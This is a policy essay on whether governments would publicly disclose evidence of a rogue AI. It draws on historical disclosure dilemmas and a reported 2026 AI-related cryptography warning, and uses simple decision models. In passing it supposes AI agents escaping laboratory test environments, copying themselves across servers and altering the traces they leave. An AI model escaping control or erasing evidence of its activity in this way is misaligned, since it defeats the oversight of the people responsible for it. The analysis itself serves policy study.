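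In *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson study what they call disclosure dilemmas, in which a government has evidence that another country is breaking an international rule but cannot show it without exposing a source. They argue that an international organisation can ease this dilemma if it can receive the evidence in confidence, assess it, and act on it without publishing it. Their cases come from nuclear proliferation, war crimes, trade disputes and foreign investment. In the last two, companies may want to protect commercial secrets for much the same reason that agencies want to protect sources.

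The nuclear cases are the closest to rogue AI. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden a large weapons programme from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA then became more willing to use intelligence from its members. In 1992 its inspectors found that North Korea's plutonium samples did not match its account of how much plutonium it had made. In a closed session in February 1993, American officials showed the IAEA's board satellite photographs of two suspected waste sites. The board demanded access to the sites. North Korea refused, and in March announced it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

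The confidential evidence helped persuade the board, though the inspectors still did not get access. The IAEA's own measurements also helped, because members did not have to rely entirely on American photographs. No international body appears to have comparable powers to inspect AI laboratories, and a body without inspectors could do little with a secret report of a rogue AI except pass it on. Governments would also have to trust the body to keep the report secret. If an AI agent had escaped from a Chinese laboratory and China had officials on the body's staff, the NSA would probably assume that the laboratory would soon hear about the report.

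### The cryptography warning of December 2026

In December 2026 the American and British governments issued a public warning based on dangerous knowledge that AI had produced, but withheld nearly all the details. Researchers were testing the models' abilities on purpose, and there is no report that the models escaped control, so this was not a case of rogue AI.

The knowledge was about the mathematics that protects the internet. Two widely used systems, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, rely on problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve. With elliptic curves, the problem is finding the secret number d in Q = dG, as with the Windows certificates. A large quantum computer could solve both kinds of problem, so NIST has published post-quantum standards that rely on different mathematics. Replacing the old systems takes years because they are built into browsers, bank networks, chips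 and much else.

Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography in use while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have not said exactly when they made the discoveries, but VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that they had been discussing the subject privately with the Trump administration since the summer. According to him, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it.

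On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum standards. VandeHei writes that the NSA issued the warning sooner than even the companies had expected. Eight large technology firms publicly supported the move. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, Paoletto quotes a cryptographer who called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

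According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the NSA also published technical guidance telling operators to find and remove several encryption methods that the government had not approved, including some that websites, software makers and cryptocurrencies widely use. The NSA did not say in the guidance that anyone had broken them. For systems that could not switch yet, it suggested larger versions of older methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap.

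Britain confirmed the discovery on 3 December. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The NCSC had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers, and he referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA. He did say that the discovery was unrelated to Anthropic's research on post-quantum mathematics, published three days earlier, which many people had confused with it.

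NIST (2026) issued a statement the same day. It also named no algorithm, according to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* by Soghoian (2026), an independent security researcher. NIST promised an earlier deadline for retiring the old standards but did not appear to address the private discoveries.

### What the advice gave away

Experts quickly began to work out the secret from the advice. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, compared the methods the NSA wanted operators to remove with those it would still accept for a while. He concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than thought, while RSA might be safe for now. He also thought the attack would run on ordinary computers, because the NSA had not mentioned a major advance in quantum computing. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects his analysis and other early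 reactions. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his firm had been briefed but that "we can't give you all the details yet". He advised people to assume that the problem affected both RSA and elliptic curves.

Neither government has confirmed Valsorda's theory, but his reasoning shows why it is hard to give useful advice while keeping the reason for it secret. If an agency told hospitals to replace only one brand of remote-access software, anyone, including a rogue AI, could guess which product had the flaw. The agency could hide the important instruction among nine unnecessary ones, but then hospitals would waste time on those nine, and some would give up before reaching the one that mattered.

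### Who should control the research?

The dispute then moved from the warning to the research itself. On 6 December Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the plans, that the NSA was considering rules for AI-powered work on cryptography (carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). The two people said the rules might require people in the AI industry to have government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, limit what commercial users could do with AI in this area, and give the NSA a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

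The same people said that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already paused such research at the NSA's request. Anthropic had held off since October and Google since November. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) traces how the public learned of the pauses, first from The Information and The New York Times and then from Axios and Reuters.

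Supporters of control can argue that a new attack on encryption is closer to a weapon than to an ordinary scientific result. Criminals or spies who stole it could read private messages or forge signatures before most organisations had switched systems. AI companies may not be able to keep foreign intelligence services out. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that encryption was "a little bit of special case" and that the government was right to decide who sees what and when. VandeHei thinks the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models and handle an encryption crisis.

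Opponents reply that other people can discover the same mathematics. Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math", since foreign companies could continue the work. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Clearances would also cause trouble for companies that employ foreign researchers, some of whom might lose access to their own work. Castro (2026) argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that limits on finding weaknesses could leave consumers, businesses and the government itself more exposed. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that major companies and independent experts share the concern about national security.

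Anthropic and OpenAI are somewhere in between. They restricted access to their findings and kept their methods secret, but defended testing as the way to find weaknesses early enough to fix them.

The argument for keeping an attack secret while people replace vulnerable systems is stronger than the argument for pausing the research. A published attack could help criminals the same day, whereas a pause would also stop the companies from checking whether the stopgaps are safe. An organisation relying on 3,072-bit RSA until 2028 would want friendly researchers to keep trying to break it.

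Giving the NSA the first look raises a different problem, because the NSA breaks codes as well as making them. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Soghoian's complaint that "you never know whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". If the NSA learned of a weakness before anyone else, it could use it against foreign targets while deciding when to tell the public. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process is supposed to weigh such uses against the public's safety, but Soghoian thinks it favours secrecy. He also asks whether the NSA already knew of these weaknesses, which the companies say have always existed, but only people with access to classified information could answer him.

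### What this suggests about a rogue AI

The episode is good evidence that the NSA will sometimes warn the public about a danger that AI has revealed, even when it could also exploit that danger. It issued the warning within months, while still trying to keep the details secret. It also told different audiences different amounts. It told Britain about the discovery through classified channels, briefed some companies, and gave everybody else advice. An agency that found a rogue AI could use the same arrangement.

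But the NSA had less to lose by warning in this case than it might with a rogue AI. The companies had brought it the knowledge voluntarily, so it had no spy or implant to protect. It held back the details mainly because they were dangerous in themselves. Since several companies were making similar progress, it also could not expect the weaknesses to stay secret for long. If the agency learned of a rogue AI from an intercept, it might be the only one that knew, and it might lose the intercept by speaking.

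The NSA also had a remedy ready, because NIST had already published the new standards. The government had been telling organisations for years to adopt them, so the new advice was mostly to do so faster. People could follow it without fully believing the claims about the secret discovery. An agency that wanted hospitals to disconnect computers because of a rogue AI would be asking for something more disruptive, with no such plan in place.

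Another part of VandeHei's report supports the case for secrecy. He writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He could not establish why the administration keeps this quiet. If he is right, officials have already judged some models too dangerous to release and have not told the public what they found, although a model that fails a government test is far from being a rogue AI.

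### A worked decision

A simple calculation with invented numbers can show when an agency would prefer a bare warning to silence or full disclosure. Suppose a rogue AI is about to do 100 units of harm, all of it avoidable in principle, and the agency values its source at 50 units. If the agency says nothing, it can avert 10 percent of the harm through its own secret efforts, with no risk to the source. A bare warning averts 40 percent but carries a 10 percent risk of losing the source. Publishing the full evidence averts 70 percent but carries an 80 percent risk.

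The value of each choice is

V = aH − qS

where H is the avoidable harm, a is the share averted, S is the value of the source and q is the chance of losing it. Silence is worth 10, a bare warning is worth 40 − 5 = 35, and full evidence is worth 70 − 40 = 30. The agency should give the bare warning, though only by a small margin.

Each of the other columns changes one assumption. In the second, the source is worth only 20. In the third, staying silent is worth an extra 30 to the agency because it could then use the AI or its methods in its own operations. In the last, the agency gives harm to the public a tenth of its full weight but values its source as before.

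| Choice | Original numbers | Source worth 20 | Offensive value of 30 | Public harm at a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 10 | 10 | **40** | **1** |
| Bare warning | **35** | 38 | 35 | −1 |
| Full evidence | 30 | **54** | 30 | −33 |

With the other numbers unchanged, a bare warning is the best choice for any source worth between about 43 and 300. Below 43 the agency should publish everything, and above 300 it should say nothing. The width of this range helps explain why officials so often settle on a bare warning. At the source's original value, silence becomes better only if the offensive value is more than 25 or the agency gives public harm less than a sixth of its full weight.

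So two agencies with the same evidence could make opposite choices without either miscalculating. The last column is also a reason to include someone from outside the agency in the decision. A health minister would probably give full weight to the harm to hospitals, while an officer who had spent six years getting into a foreign network might not.

### A warning that nobody can check

The calculation assumes that a bare warning averts 40 percent of the harm. Critics of bare warnings would say this is far too high, because people may ignore a warning if they can't see the evidence. If the warning averted only 25 percent, its value would fall from 35 to 20, and the agency would do better to publish everything.

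In March 2024 the US embassy in Moscow warned that extremists had imminent plans to attack large gatherings, including concerts. American officials also warned the Russian government privately, citing their duty to warn. On 19 March Vladimir Putin dismissed such Western warnings as blackmail meant to frighten Russians. Three days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at Crocus City Hall, a concert venue outside Moscow. *The Washington Post* later reported that the private warning had named the venue. The Russians had little trust in the Americans, so a more detailed tearline might not have helped.

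People can also react too strongly. Soghoian says the lack of solid information after the NSA's announcement led to panic, and he worries that organisations will take important systems down by rushing to replace their encryption. Wheatley reports that bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, lost more than 20 percent of its value. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, although they still advised businesses to move quickly. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, said people were reading too much into the advisories. Outsiders could not tell whether Joyce or the people panicking had the better estimate.

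Organisations responded unevenly. Google and Mozilla sped up their own changes, and Anthropic and OpenAI moved their target from several years away to the first half of 2027. The NCSC advised urgent action but kept its existing timetable, which gives organisations until the end of 2030 to move their highest-priority systems. Its officials had received the American information and still saw no need for an earlier deadline, so a company that had seen only the public advice could reasonably have decided not to hurry.

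Soghoian suggests that the government brief independent cryptographers and let them talk publicly. This could work well for a mathematical discovery, because an expert who sees a proof can check it without relying on the NSA. The companies might even be able to convince the public without revealing their method, though they would reveal which system was weak. If they had a practical attack on elliptic curves, they could publish the secret number d for a well-known test key, and anyone could confirm that multiplying the public base point G by d gives the public key Q.

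Evidence of a rogue AI is harder to check in this way. An outside expert could examine an intercepted message or a copied log but would still have to trust the agency about where it came from and whether anything was missing. No simple calculation could show that nobody is directing an AI. Agencies that asked for trust would also face people who remember the false claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003.

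An agency could make its warning easier to check by including signs people can find for themselves, such as the address an AI agent contacts or the name of a file it leaves behind. A hospital that found the file would have its own proof of a break-in, and the agency would not have to explain how it knew what to look for. But these are the signs an AI could change most easily, so hospitals that searched a day later might find nothing and conclude that the agency had been wrong.

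## Does it matter whose AI it is? Lessons from rivals' and allies' accidents

An American president might be glad to announce that a Chinese laboratory had lost control of an AI, but would find it much harder to say the same of a British laboratory, an American company or the NSA, even if the evidence were as good and the danger as great. People who expect disclosure often have the first case in mind, since Biden's officials were exposing a rival in 2022, while people who expect secrecy tend to think of the others. Both could be right, in which case the public would hear about rogue AI mainly when it belonged to a rival.

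Intelligence services have several times learned of dangerous events that other states were hiding. For three of these events, a nuclear accident, an anthrax leak and a suspected nuclear test, enough files are now declassified for historians to compare what American officials knew with what they told the public.

### The explosion near Kyshtym

On 29 September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a secret Soviet plutonium plant near the town of Kyshtym in the Urals. The tank's cooling had failed and nobody had noticed. Thomas Rabl, writing for the Environment & Society Portal in 2012, says the explosion burst a 160-ton concrete cover and scattered radioactive material over 20,000 square kilometres, where 270,000 people lived. The authorities evacuated and demolished more than 20 villages without giving a reason.

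The CIA heard about an accident within eight months. On 23 May 1958 its officers reported that Soviet visitors to the Brussels world's fair were independently describing an accidental atomic explosion in the region. In a March 1959 report, an informant said that food shops in one town had closed for two days, and that leading citizens had angered their neighbours by wearing radiation counters ordinary people couldn't get. Another informant, in 1961, described villages that the authorities had burned down, whose inhabitants had left with only the clothes they were wearing. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has released these reports in its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request*.

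The CIA published none of this for almost twenty years. In November 1976, the exiled Soviet scientist Zhores Medvedev wrote in *New Scientist* that buried nuclear waste had exploded in the Urals, and an American campaign group asked the agency for its files. A year later the CIA released 14 documents, three of which were press items, and withheld 15 others, citing exemptions for classified information, sources and methods, and personal privacy. *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster*, a New Zealand Press Association article, reported the group's complaint.

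Rabl writes that the CIA kept quiet to protect the image of the young nuclear industry and to avoid questions about Hanford, the US government's plutonium site in Washington State. He cites no document for this motive, and the released reports suggest simpler reasons for the silence of the 1950s. The informants disagreed about basic facts. One dated the accident to the winter of 1957, another dated it to March 1958, and a third described an explosion in 1961 that may have been a different event or a muddled memory. Some of them had probably left relatives in the Soviet Union. The rumour was also already public. Soran and Stillman (1982) point out in *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster* that in April 1958 a Copenhagen newspaper wrote about a catastrophic Soviet nuclear accident, and that an Austrian newspaper did so in 1959.

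In October 1978, a CIA official did put a motive for secrecy in writing. Advisers on nuclear intelligence had suggested that the agency publish an unclassified account of the accident. *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (1978), a secret memo to the CIA's director, recommended against it because Americans were arguing fiercely about reactor safety and nuclear waste storage, and the agency might "get caught in the middle of this one".

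This is good evidence that a domestic argument about a technology can discourage an agency from publishing what it knows about a rival's accident, but weak evidence that the CIA was shielding the nuclear industry. The advisers wanted to publish to correct what they saw as Medvedev's exaggerations, and the official thought that an explosion of nuclear waste was "scientifically incredible". Their proposed statement would have reassured Americans about nuclear waste, so the official, who was protecting the CIA from a controversy, if anything hurt the industry.

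The official was also wrong about the explosion, and so were many government scientists. In January 1978 the Energy Department told Congress that its safety analysts could not conceive of a credible accident in which waste exploded. Soran and Stillman, at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, accepted that an area east of Kyshtym was contaminated but blamed leaky reactors, acid smoke and years of carelessness. In June 1989 the Soviet government admitted that a waste tank had exploded, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*. Records that came out after the Soviet collapse showed that Medvedev had been much closer to the truth than his American critics, as Understanding Society's *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019) recounts.

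The Energy Department had read the CIA's reports and still did not treat them as a warning about its own tanks. Something similar could happen with AI if an agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory through a gap in the laboratory's test environment. American laboratories might have the same gap, but officials who worked closely with them might be slow to publicise the escape, or might just be slow to believe it.

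### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, maintenance workers at Compound 19, a Soviet military site in Sverdlovsk, failed to replace a filter in a vent. Anthrax spores drifted over part of the city and at least 68 people died. The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, so an admission would have exposed an illegal programme as well as an accident.

American intelligence agencies took most of a year to agree on the cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak. According to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), the CIA still considered a weapons accident only one possible explanation in October 1979, when it had little more than emigrants' rumours. Analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepts from the spring and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and of a visit to the city by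 the Soviet defence minister. By March 1980 the agencies agreed that an accident at the site had caused the outbreak. According to the Office of the Historian's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*, the State Department accepted this but disputed that the evidence showed an active weapons programme there.

On 17 March the American ambassador raised the matter privately in Moscow. The Carter administration was in a hurry because a conference reviewing the 1972 convention would end in Geneva that week. A State Department spokesman also publicly cited "disturbing indications" that Moscow had broken the treaty. The Soviets replied on 20 March, blaming infected meat. The diplomat who delivered the reply complained that everything the ambassador had said in private was in the press 24 hours later, according to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Embassy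 in the Soviet Union to the Department* (1980). A spokesman in Washington then called the meat story "plausible", but senior officials later said they weren't satisfied with it, as Time's *Infected meat or a weapon?* reported.

The United States exposed a rival's accident within a year, but it had earlier kept quiet about related evidence. Beecher (1980), in *US rejects Soviet anthrax claim*, reported that in 1975 satellite photographs had suggested the Soviet Union was expanding suspected germ-weapons plants in Sverdlovsk and two other towns. Officials didn't think the pictures were conclusive and decided not to confront Moscow, partly to avoid damaging détente. By March 1980 Soviet troops were in Afghanistan and détente had largely collapsed. The evidence was also better by then, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to politics.

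The British and American governments later said less in public about much stronger evidence. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of the Soviet programme's laboratories, defected to Britain and described an effort far larger than Western agencies had suspected. Both governments wanted Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms and the arms talks to succeed, and in 1990 they protested to him privately. Hoffman (2010) published Soviet documents that show the leadership debating the cover-up while it rejected these protests. Over fifteen years, Washington responded to evidence about Soviet germ weapons first with silence, then with a public accusation, and then with a private complaint.

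In 1992, Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, told President George H. W. Bush that the American accusation was correct. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had found the meat story plausible, led a team to the city that June. In *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), he and his colleagues showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the military site, and that livestock had died further along the same line. They estimated that less than a gram of spores had escaped. American weapons experts thought pounds had escaped, an amount that would have been harder to explain as defensive research.

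### The Vela flash

On 22 September 1979 the American satellite Vela 6911 recorded a double flash of light over the South Atlantic or the Indian Ocean. Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere produce this pattern, and few other events do. The shock wave briefly hides the fireball behind a shell of hot, opaque air, and the light returns when the shell cools and becomes transparent.

Many of the suspects were countries that Washington didn't want to accuse. The Wilson Center's *Interagency Intelligence Memorandum* (1979), written that December, mainly considered secret tests by South Africa, Israel, India or Pakistan, or by South Africa and Israel together. The National Security Council had asked for a study that assumed the flash was a nuclear explosion, so the memorandum isn't evidence that one took place. President Carter had brokered a peace treaty between Israel and Egypt in March. American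 law called for cutting off aid to a country that wasn't already a nuclear power if it tested a device, so a finding against Israel would have forced Carter to apply the law or find a way around it.

The administration did not announce the flash, and the public learned about it a month later from ABC News. By then, according to Burr and Cohen's *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (2016), a panel of scientists working for the CIA had found the signals consistent with a nuclear explosion. The White House set up a second panel, which concluded in mid-1980 that the flash was probably not a test. Wright and De Geer's *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (2017) explains that the panel based its argument on the satellite's two light sensors, which recorded different brightnesses for the second pulse. A distant explosion should look much the same to both sensors, but something small and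 close to the satellite might not. The panel proposed that a tiny meteoroid had hit the satellite and knocked off debris, which reflected sunlight into the sensors.

Many officials and government scientists rejected this, as studies posted by the National Security Archive (2006) show. Carter wrote in his diary in February 1980 that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had carried out a test, but he did not publish the diary until 2010. Later research has also favoured a test, though Israel has never confirmed one. In *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, De Geer and Wright (2018) found that records of radioactive iodine in the thyroids of Australian sheep and descriptions of underwater sounds from the same day were both consistent with a small nuclear explosion.

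The claim that the White House reached its finding to protect Israel is much less certain. Fairewinds' *Flash from the past*, an article from an anti-nuclear campaign group, describes an administration afraid of the news. It quotes a remark about "sheer panic" that the journalist Seymour Hersh attributed to Hodding Carter, a State Department official. The article also suggests that Washington had a motive unrelated to Israel, because announcing a test it couldn't attribute would mean admitting that its system for policing the test-ban treaty had failed. These motives are plausible, but the second panel consisted of outside scientists with a physical reason for their doubts, and the administration released a version of their report. No published document shows anyone telling them what to conclude.

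Officials who found evidence of an ally's rogue AI could be in a similar position without having to lie. A criminal gang's AI agents can leave much the same traces, so half the experts might blame a gang. The government could then publish that explanation in good faith and avoid a quarrel with Britain or Israel.

### Soviet pilots over Korea

The political scientist Austin Carson, who co-wrote the study of disclosure dilemmas with Allison Carnegie, argues in *Secret Wars* (2018) that even enemies sometimes keep each other's secrets. His theory is about foreign powers that intervene covertly in local wars. If a rival exposes the intervention, the rival's public may demand retaliation, and the intervening power may feel unable to back down publicly. If both sides keep quiet about it, they can keep the war limited. They don't need an agreement, because each can see that the other is doing the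 same.

His best-known case is the Korean War. From November 1950, Soviet pilots flew MiG-15 jets against American aircraft over North Korea. Stalin tried to hide their involvement. The planes carried Chinese or North Korean markings, and commanders told the pilots to use Korean phrases on the radio and kept them away from the front line and the open sea, where Americans might capture a downed pilot. In dogfights the pilots lapsed into Russian, and American listening posts heard them. Senior officials in Washington knew that American and Soviet airmen were killing each other, but kept it from the public. Paul Nitze, then head of policy planning at the State Department, later explained that people would have expected the government to do something about it, and the government did not want a wider war.

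The Truman administration and its successor both kept this secret, although it was a rival's and publishing it would have embarrassed Moscow badly. The case is a reason to doubt that Washington would expose a rogue AI simply because it was Chinese. If an AI from a Chinese military laboratory were damaging American power stations, a president might keep that secret for fear that voters would demand an attack on China.

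In Korea, however, the truth was more provocative than the official story, because Stalin had sent the pilots on purpose, whereas the truth about a rogue AI might be less provocative than what people already believed. If the power cuts were public and newspapers were blaming the Chinese army, an American agency could ease tensions by releasing intercepts showing that Chinese engineers had lost control of the system and were frantically trying to stop it. Carson's reasoning would then favour disclosure. It would favour silence if nobody outside government had connected the damage to China, since any announcement would start the argument that officials wanted to avoid.

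### Four possible origins

A government can treat an ally more gently than a rival without applying a double standard to the evidence itself. Let p be the chance that a suspected rogue AI is real and came from a particular country. Let B be the benefit of announcing it if that is true, E the cost of a false accusation, and D the damage that an accusation does to relations with that country whether it is true or not. The announcement is worth making if

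pB − (1 − p)E − D > 0

which means that p must be greater than (D + E) / (B + E). With invented values of 10 for B and 4 for E, and a D of only 1 for a hostile rival, officials should speak once they are about 36 percent sure. For a close ally with a D of 7, they should wait until they are about 79 percent sure. A rival with whom they were negotiating a treaty might have a D of 5, and then the threshold is 64 percent. An analyst who was 60 percent sure would see the government accuse the hostile rival and say nothing about the other two.

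The same reasoning extends to AI systems from home, although there D becomes the damage to an industry or to the agency itself.

| Origin of the rogue AI | Why officials might disclose it | Why they might stay silent | Nearest past cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival state | To discredit the rival, win over allies, or show that an apparent attack was an accident | Negotiations, fear of escalation, loss of the source | Disclosure: Sverdlovsk in 1980. Silence: the Soviet plants in 1975, Korea, Kyshtym |
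| Ally | To get help from other countries that the AI threatens | Damage to the alliance, the ally's control over shared intelligence, laws that would require punishment | Silence at first, then doubt: Vela, if it was a test |
| Domestic company | To get other companies to search for copies, or to justify new powers | Harm to the industry, questions about why regulators missed it | Silence: Kyshtym, very indirectly |
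| Own agency | To stop damage that the agency can't stop alone | Exposure of a secret operation, blame, demands for compensation | Silence: Stuxnet, and the Green Run at Hanford |

The Green Run is a useful case for the last row because the government has since documented it. In December 1949 the operators of Hanford deliberately released roughly 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine in an experiment meant to help the Air Force detect Soviet plutonium plants. The cloud spread over towns in Washington and Oregon. Nobody told the residents, who found out only in 1986, when the Energy Department released thousands of pages of old records under public pressure. The experiment had a real intelligence purpose, so the ban on classifying information to hide embarrassment would have been little help to the residents, as it would be with an escaped military AI agent.

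The row on domestic companies has the weakest support. Kyshtym involved a Soviet plant, and the 1978 memo only partly fits the inference that silence protected American industry. The models that, according to VandeHei, the Trump administration quietly rejected are closer to the subject, but none had escaped. A company may also disclose an incident that the government would rather keep quiet, perhaps because its customers have already noticed, or it may say nothing and hope that the government does the same.

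These cases are very few and not a random sample. Only one involves an ally, and it may have been a meteoroid. The files on Kyshtym and Sverdlovsk are unusually full because the Soviet Union collapsed and its successor confirmed what had happened. The table can't include any accident that two governments still keep secret, so it probably makes disclosure look more common than it is. Almost all the evidence is American and from the Cold War, and Chinese or Russian agencies might behave differently. One of them might well be the first to expose an American company's rogue AI.

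### When rivals have reason to warn each other

None of these accidents was still spreading when officials had to decide whether to disclose them. Most of the radioactive material from Kyshtym stayed in the Urals, the anthrax outbreak had ended months before the American accusation, and the Vela flash lasted less than a second. Prompt disclosure would not have made Americans any safer. But a rogue AI copying itself between countries' servers would endanger the agency's own country, and the agency would need help from abroad to stop it. If this argument is right, the Cold War cases make secrecy look more attractive than it would be with a rogue AI.

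Rivals have shared intelligence when they had an enemy or a fear in common. In August 1977 Leonid Brezhnev told Carter that Soviet satellites had detected South Africa preparing for a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert (Wilson Center, 2013). American satellites then photographed the site, and analysts came to agree with him. South Africa abandoned the site under diplomatic pressure. In January 2024 the United States warned Iran that the Islamic State was planning an attack there, shortly before bombers killed more than 90 people in Kerman. Two months later it warned Russia before the massacre at Crocus City Hall.

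In each of these cases the danger came from a third party, so the warning did not accuse the government that received it. The same would be true of a rogue AI that had escaped from a small company in a neutral country. But if the AI came from a Chinese state laboratory, American officials would have to tell Beijing about its own laboratory, and Chinese investigators would immediately ask how they knew. If it came from an American company, officials would have to admit this to a rival that the AI might already be harming.

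Governments faced this second problem with nuclear power. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing until Swedish instruments detected the fallout. That September, countries adopted a convention that requires a state to notify others quickly if an accident at one of its civilian reactors may send radiation across a border. The duty falls on the state that had the accident, not on a foreign agency that detects it. Reporting accidents involving nuclear weapons is voluntary. Governments do not appear to have adopted a comparable treaty for AI.

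The warning about Kerman was also a private message between governments, as was Brezhnev's letter to Carter. So a shared danger is a good reason to expect an agency to tell its rivals, but a weaker reason to expect it to tell the public. For example, American and Chinese officials could exchange the addresses of infected servers every morning while telling hospitals in both countries only to change their passwords.

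## Would the evidence be believed?

An agency that publishes evidence puts its source at risk whether or not anyone believes the evidence. Officials can justify that risk if they expect people to believe them, as America's allies eventually did in 2022. They have much less reason to take it if they expect a repeat of the arguments over Iraq.

Disbelief can reverse the earlier worked decision, in which publishing the full evidence was worth 70 − 40 = 30, compared with 10 for silence. Suppose publication averts the full 70 units of harm only if everyone who needs to act believes the agency. If only half of them do, it averts 35 units and is worth 35 − 40 = −5. Publication beats silence only if more than about 71 percent believe the agency. A bare warning needs only 37.5 percent because it puts the source at less risk, but people also have less reason to believe a warning without evidence.

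### Powell at the United Nations

On 5 February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, tried to persuade the UN Security Council that Iraq was hiding banned weapons. He showed far more raw intelligence than governments usually do, including recordings of conversations between Iraqi officers, satellite photographs, and drawings of trucks that supposedly made biological weapons. He said his statements rested on "solid sources" and that Iraq had at least 100 tons of chemical agent, which he called a conservative estimate. He also said most American experts thought Iraq had bought certain aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, though he admitted that others disagreed.

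After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, only some munitions from before 1991. It concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had wanted the tubes for rockets. The story about the trucks came mainly from an Iraqi in Germany, codenamed Curveball, whom the CIA had not questioned before the war. In 2011 he told *The Guardian* that he had made it up.

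The recordings were genuine, but American analysts had misunderstood at least one of them. In it, one officer told another to remove "nerve agents" from wireless instructions, and Powell presented this as part of a cover-up. Kevin Woods and two colleagues, who later studied captured Iraqi records for the US military, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2006 that the order reflected an attempt to comply with UN demands, and that American analysts had interpreted it in light of a decade of Iraqi deceit.

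An agency could make the same mistake with an AI laboratory. A manager's message to "delete every copy before Monday" could mean that staff were hunting for an escaped agent or clearing old test files off a server. An analyst who already suspected an escape would probably choose the first reading, and publishing the exact words wouldn't correct the error.

### The Korean airliner

In September 1983 the United States used intercepts to prove that a Soviet fighter had shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, and then made claims that the intercepts could not prove. The attack, near the island of Sakhalin, killed all 269 people on board. On 6 September the American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, played the UN Security Council a recording of the pilot reporting that he had destroyed his target. The Soviet government, which had been evasive about what happened to the airliner, admitted that day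 that its fighter had stopped the flight.

President Reagan had said that the pilot could not have mistaken the plane for anything but a civilian airliner. The recording did not establish this, and the administration did not mention at first that an American reconnaissance plane had been flying in the same area earlier that night, which made such a mistake more plausible. Kirkpatrick also told the Council that nothing on the recording suggested the pilot had fired warning shots. Five days later the State Department published a corrected transcript, in which the pilot reported firing bursts from his cannon.

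In 1993 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, reviewed the case using recordings and flight data that Russia had handed over. It found that Soviet commanders had assumed they were tracking an American reconnaissance plane and had not tried hard enough to identify it. Alvin Snyder, who produced the video shown at the Council, later wrote that he had received only part of the recording and that the video was wrong.

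Kirkpatrick's evidence showed what the pilot did much more clearly than what he and his commanders thought they were doing. Evidence of rogue AI would probably have a similar gap, because an agency can record a break-in much more easily than find out whether anybody ordered it.

### Syria and the House of Commons

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in suburbs of Damascus. British Prime Minister David Cameron wanted Parliament to support military action against the Syrian government. On 29 August, the day of the debate, his office published a letter from the chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which gives ministers agreed assessments. The committee thought it "highly likely" that the Syrian government was responsible and saw no plausible alternative. On the scale British analysts use today, "highly likely" means roughly an 80 to 90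 percent chance.

The letter said some of the intelligence was highly sensitive but that Cameron had seen all of it. The MPs had not seen all of it. The committee also admitted it could find no obvious reason for the Syrian government to launch such a large attack at that time. Cameron told the Commons that nobody could be completely certain who was responsible, and that Iraq had "well and truly poisoned" public opinion. He lost the vote by 285 to 272.

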